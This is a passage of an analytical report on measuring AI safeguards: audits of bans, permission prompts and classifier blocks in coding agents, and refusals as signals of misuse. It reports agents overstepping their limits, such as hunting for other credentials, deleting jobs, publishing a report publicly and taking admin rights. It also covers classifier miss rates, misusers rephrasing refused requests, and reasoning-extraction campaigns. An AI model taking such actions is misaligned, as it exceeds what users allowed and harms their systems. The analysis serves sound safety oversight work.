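A random audit could fill most of the gap. Anthropic would take a random sample of the 11 million or so bans that were not appealed, and reviewers would judge each account without seeing the classifier's verdict. The sample should include some accounts that were never banned, so that reviewers can't assume every account broke the rules. Two people should judge each account independently, and the company should publish how often they disagreed. The disagreement rate would address Facebook's objection about ambiguous cases by showing how many there are.

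Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 of these bans and judge 60 of them, or 3%, wrong. The margin of error is about 0.75 percentage points either way, so the number of wrongful bans among the 11 million is probably between 250,000 and 410,000. If the reviewers found no mistakes, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 16,500 of the bans (0.15%) were wrong. With two reviewers per account and 15 minutes per judgement, the audit would take 1,000 hours, which is little work for a company that handles nearly 400,000 appeals in six months.

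A second sample, from the roughly 356,000 appeals that Anthropic did not grant, would show how often reviewers repeat the original mistake. The company should use different reviewers for this, since the original reviewers would be checking their own decisions.

An audit of this kind takes much less work than a random search for rare bad sessions among ordinary users, because reviewers only have to estimate what share of a known group of bans is wrong. A few thousand cases are enough for a useful estimate.

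The audit's reviewers can judge only the data that the company has kept, and data-protection rules may limit what it keeps. Reviewers may also lack context that the user would have supplied in an appeal, such as proof of permission to test a system's security. Anthropic could ask some of the sampled users to explain, but those who reply would again be a self-selected group.

### Who appeals and who doesn't

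Davy notes that people and groups differ considerably in how readily they appeal. There is little direct evidence about which wrongly banned people don't appeal, but the procedures offer some clues.

Users who don't know what they did wrong have trouble writing a good appeal. In a complaint about TikTok, the civil-rights group GFF says that users often can't tell why the platform suspended their account or removed a post, and that asking for an explanation frequently doesn't help. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) describes the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's Facebook and Instagram don't let users challenge decisions effectively. A platform with a frustrating appeal form could make many mistakes and still have few successful appeals.

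At Anthropic, a banned user has to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. This is a small obstacle for a paying customer who wants to recover months of conversations. Somebody who has lost access to their email, or who can open another free account, may be less likely to appeal, in which case wrongful bans of free users would be underrepresented among the appeals.

Very few people go beyond the first appeal. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 out-of-court disputes about the largest platforms, or roughly one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a reported outcome. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't charge users, but they have to fill in its forms in one of seven languages, so speakers of most EU languages can't use it unless they also know one of those seven.

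A few organisations can also dominate the record. Three civil-society groups accounted for more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 disputes in which the centre reviewed content that a platform had left up. One, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases. Groups like these know the rules and can choose strong cases, so their success rate reflects the posts they selected more than the average moderation decision. A sudden rise in disputes may mean that one organisation has started a campaign.

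### Harm that nobody appeals

Appeals by banned users can only expose safeguards that are too strict. Someone who uses an AI model to write scam messages and keeps their account has nothing to appeal. A company could reduce the number of bans it reverses by banning only the most blatant offenders, which would leave more harmful accounts in use.

Finding safeguards that are too lenient requires reports from other people. Social media platforms receive many such reports, and the people who make them can appeal if the platform takes no action. These appeals are less common than appeals by uploaders whose content was restricted, and they seem to succeed less often. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok received 221,090 appeals from people who had reported content, about a seventh as many as from uploaders. It removed or restricted 12,976 items as a result, or about 6 per 100 appeals, compared with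 59 reversals per 100 appeals by uploaders.

The gap is even wider at Tumblr, a blogging platform. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 3,488 successful appeals by users against restrictions on their own content or accounts, while Automattic's *Report Appeals* lists none by people who had reported somebody else. Automattic classed 159 of the 161 appeals by reporters as invalid, which can happen when people use the form to report something new. The lack of successful appeals by reporters therefore doesn't show that Tumblr handled nearly all reports correctly.

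When independent reviewers looked at content that platforms had left up, they often found violations. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 63% of these disputes, compared with 52% of disputes about removed content. Organised groups chose many of the cases, so the 63% can't be used to estimate how much reported content platforms wrongly leave up. But it shows that a substantial number of harmful posts stayed up after being reported, and appeals by restricted users would not have revealed them.

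People are also more likely to report a harm when it has a victim who notices it and has something to gain from reporting it. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) lists 741,820 legal notices about YouTube in the first half of 2025, of which 422,018 concerned copyright and 2,323 concerned violent extremism. Copyright owners and their representatives presumably sent most of the copyright notices. These numbers partly reflect how much of each kind of content exists, but also who has the time and money to look for it.

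User reports are likely to be even weaker for AI services, because most conversations are private. Anyone can report a hateful video on TikTok, but the only person who sees a harmful exchange with Claude is usually the one who asked for it. A fraud victim may not know that an AI model wrote the email they received, let alone which account was responsible. For a report to be useful, the victim would need to know where to send it, and the company would need a way to match the email to a conversation.

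## Approvals, denials and skipped permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent's permission prompt appears before the action, unlike an appeal, which comes after a decision has taken effect. People who accept a decision without appealing leave no record, but software can log every answer to a prompt, so the logs could show how often users agree with the agent as well as how often they object. They can show this only if users read the prompts, and evidence from 2026 suggests that many don't.

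### Permission settings and what they leave in the log

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes how much Claude Code may do without asking. The choice of setting also determines which decisions a log can contain:

| Setting | Who decides | What the log gets |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user, for most edits, shell commands and network access | "Accept" or "reject", with a code for the user's choice |
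| Standing allow rule | A rule that the user or company wrote earlier | "Accept", attributed to configuration |
| Auto mode | A second AI model, called the classifier, for most actions with the potential to do damage | Probably an entry attributed to configuration, plus a list of blocked actions |
| Bypass mode | Nobody, with a few exceptions | "Accept", attributed to configuration |

Another mode lets the agent edit project files without asking. A user who dislikes an edit undoes it later in the editor, so the log contains no denial.

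According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the label "configuration" can mean that a rule matched, that the permission mode allowed the action, that the user had given permission earlier in the session, or that the tool was harmless. The entry doesn't show which of these applied, so a developer who has carefully allowed three test commands can produce the same entries as one who has turned off every prompt.

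The log of mode changes helps tell these developers apart, but it may miss sessions that start in bypass mode, because their mode never changes. Users can enter bypass mode only in a session they launched with it enabled, so a company that wants to count bypasses should also record how each session began.

A company can write deny rules that apply in every mode, including bypass mode. Anthropic explains that the program enforces permission rules regardless of the model's input or output. A log from bypass mode can therefore contain rejections, but they come from rules rather than from a human reviewer.

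OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps similar records. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026), a practitioner's guide, lists seven types of event, including one for the decision whether to allow a tool call and one for the tool's result. A companion guide, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), gives a query that finds every shell command a user approved in the past day. Vaughan argues that a company can use these records to prove that no shell command ran in production without a matching rule or explicit human approval. That may satisfy an auditor, but the records don't show whether the user read a command before approving it.

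Vaughan also recommends keeping only a 10% sample for routine monitoring, because a team of 50 engineers generates so much data. Sampling is sensible for tracking costs or speed, but if it also covers denials, a company whose users deny 30 commands a day will keep records of only about three. It would be better to store every denial and sample the approvals.

### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when Claude Code writes a plan and asks for approval before changing anything, users reject the plan 39% of the time.

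The gap between rejections of plans and rejections of permission prompts suggests that people pay attention when a request is worth reading. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user expects to make a decision. Permission prompts can arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day, often for routine commands. But the gap alone doesn't measure approval fatigue, because most routine commands deserve approval and rejecting a plan is a normal part of writing one. The menu option is "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change.

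A rejected plan is therefore weak evidence of misalignment. Even if users rejected every plan that contained a misaligned step, a rejection could raise the odds of such a step only about 2.6-fold (100% divided by 39%). The same calculation for a permission prompt gives a factor of 33 because denials are so rare, so a denial could be an excellent signal if people reliably denied bad commands. The user's explanation of what is wrong with a plan may be more useful than the rejection itself, just as clinicians' comments revealed more about broken alerts than the override rate did.

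Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% had allowed all shell commands and another 43% had allowed general-purpose interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

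A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those users had probably isolated the agent so that it couldn't damage their main computer, since Anthropic recommends the mode for isolated environments. Before treating a bypass as a warning sign, an analyst needs to know where the session ran and what the agent could access.

The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that people saw, and the users who found prompts most annoying had often removed them. The remaining prompts came from commands that nobody had got round to allowing and from users who preferred to be asked.

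### The test with a planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out whether people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Airport security tests its X-ray screeners in the same way.

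The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers denied 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
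| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% instead of 89.0%.

Testers also denied a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, which resembles clinicians' fatigue with alerts. But some of the drop may have another cause. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

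### Limits of the test

The testers were not working on their own code, and a ruined test environment would not have harmed them, so a developer with access to a live customer database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes by an agent often look like reasonable steps towards the task. Both of these features of the study probably made the testers look better than ordinary users.

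The swap may also have made the commands easier for the classifier to catch. The classifier compares an action with what the user asked for, and a planted command presumably had little to do with the tester's task. An earlier version missed 17% when Anthropic tested it on real actions by its own agents, compared with 11% here.

The published results also lack a false-alarm rate, which is how often the testers and the classifier each stopped harmless commands in the same sessions. The study needed this rate because a tester or classifier that stopped every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Anthropic's separate test on its employees' ordinary work suggests that the classifier rarely stops harmless commands, but that test used different commands and an earlier version of the classifier.

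These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but the study's main result would hold even if the figures were far off. If developers on real projects were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve about 59% of clearly dangerous commands.

### Dangerous commands in the log

If users behave like these testers, most dangerous commands will appear in the log as approved. Suppose, as an invented base rate, that one prompt in 10,000 proposes a dangerous command. Out of a million prompts, 100 would be dangerous, and users would approve 86 of them and deny 14. If users denied 3% of all prompts, the log would contain about 30,000 denials. A reviewer who read every denied command would find roughly one dangerous command per 2,000, and would miss the 86 that users allowed to run.

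Denied commands are still about 4.5 times as likely to be dangerous as commands overall (13.6% versus 3%), so reviewing them will find more danger than reviewing random ones. Approved commands are only about a tenth less likely to be dangerous than commands overall, so a company would be wrong to treat them as checked and exclude them from later review. It would also be wrong to treat an approval as proof that the user wanted the result, for example in a dispute about who was responsible for a deleted database.

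Denials probably also become a weaker signal over the course of a day. If users catch 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts and still deny 3% of all commands, a denial multiplies the odds that a command is dangerous by only 1.7. Users may also deny fewer harmless commands as they tire, which would preserve some of the signal, but Anthropic hasn't published the overall denial rate by session length.

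### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 for damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

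Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap appeared at every severity level it tested.

The comparison supports the planted-command study in one respect, by showing that serious unrequested actions do get through manual approval. It is much weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference, because users choose their own mode and some choose manual approval for dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

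This alone could produce the gap. In an invented example, sessions that touch production systems have a 21% chance of serious harm in either mode, and other sessions have none. If 30% of the flagged manual sessions and 11% of the flagged auto sessions touched production, the harm rate would be 6.3% for manual sessions and about 2.3% for auto sessions, even though neither mode was safer.

Anthropic graded only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary use, and the safety systems may detect problems better in one mode than in the other. It also didn't publish the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. Assigning users to a mode at random and grading a random sample of their sessions would make the comparison fairer.

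### Denials as a source of test cases

Denials are a poor alarm, but they have been useful as a source of test data. Anthropic used denials and later flags to collect the 52 real overeager actions on which it tested its classifier before releasing auto mode in March 2026.

In one such case from the company's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. In another, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on the shared cluster and tried to delete it. Neither agent was trying to cause harm. It would be hard to invent examples like these, in which an agent overreaches while trying to help.

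The low precision of denials matters less when a team uses them to build a test set, because it can discard thousands that reflect a change of mind or a clumsy command as long as it finds a few dozen real cases. Even so, Anthropic explains that its test set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone has to capture and label the attempt.

The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Sometimes it counted the approval of a similar action earlier in the session as permission. If users approve commands without reading them, those approvals can mislead both the classifier and the analyst.

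When Anthropic showed the classifier the agent's own messages and the results of its commands, performance on the test set dropped, so Anthropic now removes both. A version that saw only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic made some of these design choices using the same 52 cases, so the miss rate on new cases may be somewhat higher.

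A more serious problem is that the set omits actions nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 52 came from denials and how many from later flags. That split would be useful because an action that someone approved and then regretted is direct evidence of what permission prompts fail to catch.

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, started from ordinary work instead. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how the company took about 12 hours of its developers' sessions, removed common duplicates and labelled 6,122 actions. This worked well for checking that its classifier would not block routine work, but the worst cases were too rare to appear often, so Cursor generated artificial ones, such as agents that read secrets or change live data. A test set built from denials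 and flags can add mistakes that nobody thought to invent.

### Experienced users

Denials also become a less complete record as users gain experience. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

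These users had probably switched from approving each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something looked wrong. An analyst who counted only denials would miss this oversight, even though the users were stopping the agent nearly twice as often.

An interruption may also be more informative than a denial, because the user has to notice something without being asked. A prompt forces the user to choose, and someone who is irritated or in a hurry may click No. But an interruption may come too late, after the agent has already run the command, and, like a denial, it may reflect only a change of mind.

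The study compared users at different stages, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the beginning. The default setting may also explain part of the shift. According to the study's text, as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence all along but taken a while to find the setting.

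The interruption rate can rise without the agent getting worse, and it can fall for reasons other than neglect. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent may have needed less help, or the staff may have watched it less closely.

### When the denial rate changes

Companies could still watch the denial rate for sudden changes, much as hospitals track the number of alerts. Suppose users have denied 3.0% of permission prompts for months. After a model update, they deny 3.6% of the next 20,000, or 720 instead of the expected 600.

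If each prompt were independent of the others, the standard error of the rate (its typical random variation) would be:

√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0012, or 0.12 percentage points

The 0.6-point increase would be about 5 standard errors. An increase that large would happen by chance less than once in a million times. This calculation assumes the old rate of 3.0% is known exactly, which is reasonable only if the company has far more data from before the update.

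But prompts are not independent, because the same developers answer many of them, and some developers deny often while others almost never do. If one developer disliked the new model and denied 126 of 200 prompts instead of the usual 6, that person alone would account for all 120 extra denials.

Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by a factor. When every user answers the same number of prompts, m, and the correlation between two answers from the same user is ρ, the factor is:

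1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 users who each answer 200 prompts, a correlation of about 0.1 gives a factor of 20. The 20,000 prompts then contain only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 20, which brings it to 0.54 points, so the increase is only about 1.1 standard errors. Chance would produce an increase at least that large about one time in seven.

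An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing each user's denial rate before and after the update. If 80 of the 100 users deny more often than before, the increase is probably real. If three users account for most of it, the next step is to talk to them.

Even a real increase in the denial rate may come from a change in the tasks rather than in the model. Suppose users deny 2% of routine commands and 8% of commands that release software to customers. If release commands grow from 17% to 27% of prompts because a deadline is approaching, the overall denial rate rises from 3.0% to 3.6%, although users deny each type of command at the same rate as before.

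A change in settings can also raise the denial rate without any extra denials. For example, if a sixth of the 20,000 prompts ask to run the company's test suite and nobody ever denies them, an administrator might add a rule to allow those commands automatically. The 600 denials remain, but the number of prompts falls to 16,667, so the denial rate rises from 3% to 3.6%. The agent then seems to have got worse, although the administrator has only removed pointless prompts.

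Anthropic's figures show how hard it is to interpret changes in the approval rate. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%, so the share they didn't approve had more than halved. The agent may have improved, users may have become more careless, or the prompts may have changed as people added rules and moved to auto mode. Anthropic may also have counted differently in the two articles.

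To isolate the effect of a model update, a company could assign the old and new models to users at random during the same weeks and keep their settings fixed. It could then compare denials user by user. With random assignment, a deadline or a new rule would affect both groups about equally.

This would work for common problems, such as a model that often edits the wrong files, but not for rare and dangerous ones. At the invented base rate of one in 10,000, the 20,000 prompts would contain two dangerous commands. If the new model issued dangerous commands ten times as often, they would contain 20, and users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would deny about three. Those three would be undetectable in a total of 600 denials, which would vary by about 24 from chance even without clustering. The company would have to read the denied commands or review the agent's actions another way.

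### When a classifier makes the decisions

Coding agents are now producing fewer records of human decisions. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and newer versions use it by default in interactive sessions on almost every plan. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. Cursor has also made its own classifier the default for new users. The classifiers' blocks and users' decisions to overrule them are becoming the main records.

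A block by Claude Code's classifier provides more information than a typical denial. Claude Code notifies the user and adds the blocked action to a list, usually with the rule that the classifier applied, such as data exfiltration (sending private data to an outside destination). The rule serves as a reason code, so a tired person doesn't have to pick one. A company can also run a small program after each denial to capture the exact command, according to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode.

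Blocks are also much better evidence of danger than human denials, at least on Anthropic's figures from March. On 10,000 real actions by employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, and it caught 83% of the 52 dangerous ones. With the same invented base rate, a million actions would produce about 83 correct blocks and 4,000 mistaken ones. About one block in 49 would be of a dangerous action, compared with one human denial in 2,200. The comparison is rough because it combines tests on different commands, but the gap is too large for moderate errors to reverse.

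Some blocks have prevented serious damage inside Anthropic, including in three cases where an agent tried to do more than the user had asked. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to stop processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, chose a role with full administrative control.

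Companies count blocks in different ways:

| Source | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Permission prompts that users rejected | 3% |
| Gusto, since mid-May 2026 | Sessions with at least one block by Claude Code's classifier | About 10% |
| Cursor | Actions blocked, out of those its classifier reviewed | About 4% |
| Cursor | Chats in which the user was interrupted at least once | About 7% |

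These figures can't be compared directly. A long session has more chances to include a block than a short one, and Cursor's classifier reviews only a small share of actions because allow rules and isolated environments cover many of the others. A block doesn't always interrupt the user, because in both products the classifier reports the block to the agent, which often finds another way to do the task. Gomes and McPeak write that some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The drop to 4% presumably reflects a better way of choosing what to block rather than a tenfold improvement in the agents.

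A classifier also changes over time. Anthropic has added new categories of blocked action in several versions of Claude Code, so an update can increase the number of blocks even if the agent behaves as before. A company can check for this by running the old and new classifiers on the same stored actions, which is impossible with people. Cursor runs the same case repeatedly to see whether the verdict is stable. If the classifier allows an action six times and blocks it four times, its instructions are probably unclear, and a single block is weak evidence about the action.

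If the classifier fails to give a usable answer, Claude Code denies the action as a precaution and leaves it off the list of blocked actions. An analyst who counted every automatic denial as a block could mistake a technical outage for a rise in misbehavior.

### When users overrule the classifier

Users can tell Claude Code to retry an action the classifier has blocked, or add an exception for the future. They are then overriding a safeguard, like a doctor who proceeds past a drug warning, and the same competing explanations apply. The classifier may have lacked a fact that the user knew. By default it trusts only the current project and its connected servers, so it may block an upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic says repeated denials for the same destination usually mean the classifier is missing context.

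As with risk scores, comparing users can help show whether the rule or the person is at fault. If 40 developers overrule blocks on the same internal server, the company should probably add the server to the trusted list. If one developer repeatedly overrules blocks on sending data outside the company and no colleague does, a reviewer has a reason to look at the commands, though that developer's job may be to send files to customers.

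While auto mode is on, Claude Code's classifier never approves certain actions, including data exfiltration. A change of permission mode soon after the classifier blocks one of these actions may therefore be more informative than either event alone. The log includes the time and direction of mode changes, so an analyst can link them to blocks from the same session. These articles from Anthropic and Cursor do not give the share of blocks that users overrule, so it is not yet possible to say how common such patterns are in ordinary work.

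Users' answers to permission prompts may be more informative when the prompts are rarer. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and prompts the user to decide. These prompts concern actions flagged as suspicious, so users who see only a few have more reason to read each one than if they saw hundreds of routine requests. But if most are false alarms, users may learn to approve them automatically too.

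The new records can't show which actions the classifier allows by mistake. Employees who no longer see prompts will deny fewer actions, so Anthropic will collect fewer cases in which a person caught something the classifier would have missed. If the company replaced those cases with actions the classifier had blocked, the test set would contain only actions it already catches, and the classifier's measured miss rate would fall towards zero even if it hadn't improved.

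Planted cases can fill part of this gap. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to real use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses and were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. To estimate the rate for ordinary mistakes, people would have to review a random sample of the actions the classifier allowed, with enough time to read them properly.

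## Refusals and repeated attempts as signs of misuse

When a classifier blocks a coding agent's action, people usually suspect the agent, but when a chat model refuses a request or a classifier blocks it, they suspect the user. Some users who keep asking are trying to misuse the model.

### What a service can record

A classifier's block is easy to log because the classifier assigns the request to a category, such as biological weapons, and typically produces a confidence score. When the model itself refuses, it just writes a reply, so the service needs another program to recognise the refusal and decide how to count a reply that helps with only part of the request.

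If the log also includes the account and the time, an analyst can see what the user did next:

| After the refusal, the user... | Possible sign of misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | They found help elsewhere | They accepted the refusal or lost interest |
| Rephrases the request | They are hiding its purpose | They are explaining a purpose the model misunderstood |
| Repeats the request many times | They are determined to get an answer | They think the refusal is a glitch |
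| Returns later with related work | They carried on without the model | They changed their plans |

A user who takes a refused request to another company's model leaves the same record as one who gives up. Software can also inflate the count of repeated attempts by automatically resending a failed request, perhaps fifty times, so an analyst should group identical attempts and count them as one request.

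### From one refusal to a pattern

In an invented example, ordinary users are refused in 2% of their conversations and misusers in 30%, so a refusal is 15 times as likely in a misuser's conversation. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, a single refusal raises the chance that the account is a misuser's to only about 1 in 6,700.

Now take an account with refusals in 5 of its 20 conversations. Each refusal multiplies the odds of misuse by 15. Each of the other 15 conversations lowers the odds a little, because misusers have fewer conversations without a refusal:

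(0.30 ÷ 0.02)⁵ × (0.70 ÷ 0.98)¹⁵ ≈ 4,900

If 100 of 10 million accounts belong to misusers and each account has 20 conversations, about 18 of the misusers' accounts and about 366 ordinary accounts will have exactly five refusals. An account with five refusals therefore has only about a 5% chance of belonging to a misuser, even though that record is about 4,900 times more likely for a misuser's account than for an ordinary one.

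A service would probably review every account with five or more refusals. That rule would catch 76 of the 100 misusers along with 386 ordinary users, so about one flagged account in six would belong to a misuser. Reviewers could easily review all 462 accounts. But if the service banned them all automatically, it would punish about five innocent people for every misuser. Also reporting them to the police would be a worse error.

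According to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), much of the activity OpenAI investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The company therefore focuses on how a user behaves over time instead of on isolated exchanges.

An account does not always correspond to one person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one operator in Bangladesh who used 29 accounts to produce fake news, and a single account that relayed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. Criminals also used stolen credentials, which made their activity look like the legitimate owner's. Counting refusals by account can therefore split one person's record across several accounts, or attribute a thief's requests to the account's owner.

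### People whose work attracts refusals

The invented example has only two kinds of user, but in practice people with legitimate reasons can make requests that closely resemble a misuser's. A security researcher may ask how an attack works in order to stop it, a clinician may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a novelist may ask how a character could poison someone.

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to somebody like this, and the model also refuses them in 30% of conversations. Of the 10 million accounts, 10,000 belong to such people, and 7,625 of those have five or more refusals. The same rule now flags about 8,090 accounts, of which 76, or roughly 1 in 106, belong to misusers. Collecting more conversations wouldn't separate the two groups, because they have the same refusal rate. A reviewer would have to look at what the requests were about and what the person seemed to be doing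 with the answers.

The refusals one user receives aren't independent of each other, just as one developer's answers to permission prompts aren't. A novelist stuck on a chapter might start five conversations about the same scene, and if the model refuses the first, it will probably refuse the others. The right multiplier could then be closer to 15 than to 4,900. Counting separate topics would reduce this problem.

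Studies of needless refusals give another reason to doubt that these refusals are independent. Researchers test models with harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and models trained to be safe have refused some of them. These refusals cluster around particular words and subjects, so the same people are likely to get them repeatedly. The failure rate on these tests can't be used for the 2% in the example, because researchers choose the questions for being tricky. To estimate needless refusals in ordinary use, a service would need a random audit, as with bans. Anthropic published no such estimate with its misuse cases.

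Two other figures suggest that suspicious-looking activity is often innocent. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others used it to run them. At that ratio, if a classifier flagged every conversation containing a scam message, about three in four flags would be wrong, and many would fall on potential victims. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity that it linked to institutions of what it calls adversarial states, it identified about 35 separate research projects, and most were ordinary civilian work.

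### How companies found some misusers

Companies' threat reports show whether refusals have helped in real investigations, but only for selected cases. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones. Even a broader Anthropic study covered only 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, a tiny fraction of all its bans, chosen because the company had enough detail about the attackers' techniques. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as its general sources of leads.

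In one case, a block clearly started the investigation. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic explains that such research could help with vaccines but could also make the virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. That combination worried the reviewers enough to investigate further, although the classifier had apparently blocked every related exchange.

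An unauthorised platform served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. It used a competitor's model as a fallback for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

The reviewers didn't need a long pattern of refusals here, because the request was specific and unusual and they could connect it to an institution. A block in a rare category can be far stronger evidence than the average refusal in the invented example, so a service shouldn't give every refusal the same weight. The case also shows that a falling refusal count can mislead. If a platform sends the worst requests elsewhere, Claude refuses fewer of them even though the research continues.

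A user who returns after a refusal can reveal a lot about what they are doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister soon afterwards. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

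OpenAI then found matching hashtags and memes online, which had attracted very little attention. In its account of the campaign, the company doesn't say what first drew its attention to the user, so the refusal may have played no part in detection. The refusal was still useful for interpreting the later request. A status report alone might have come from somebody documenting other people's propaganda, but this user had earlier asked for help planning the campaign. If OpenAI had banned the account right after the refusal, it would have missed the evidence that the campaign went ahead.

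The third case comes closest to a pattern of refusals and repeated attempts. A customer used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, with about 1,000 fake social media accounts. Claude refused or partly refused several requests, including after it identified a fabricated dossier as political defamation. Each time, the customer revised the request and carried on. Anthropic says its internal detections found the customer's account, but doesn't say whether the refusals or the new attempts triggered them.

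Other cases leave the same gap:

| Case | What the safeguards did | What led to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic | Claude refused to name real people as militants | A tip from outside investigators, according to Anthropic |
| Developers of guided weapons in Yemen | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all | Internal investigations into suspected weapons work; the role of the blocks is unclear |
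| Iranian malware developer | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Surveillance by Chinese security bodies | Claude refused one user's request but later gave in; another user met no intervention over many sessions | Anthropic doesn't say |
| Russian-speaking malware developers | ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious code but answered innocuous-looking ones | OpenAI doesn't say |

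Anthropic doesn't say whether the refusal came before or after the tip, so the first row doesn't prove that the company overlooked a refusal until outsiders stepped in.

Repeated attempts are the strongest sign of misuse when no ordinary user would make so many. Anthropic describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 requests to test different ways of extracting Claude's reasoning, which it wanted for training its own model. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the methods that had worked. A service has the best chance of preventing such a campaign if it notices the failed attempts as they happen, because the later requests may produce few refusals. Anthropic doesn't say whether it noticed the test at the time.

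### Misuse that produces no refusals

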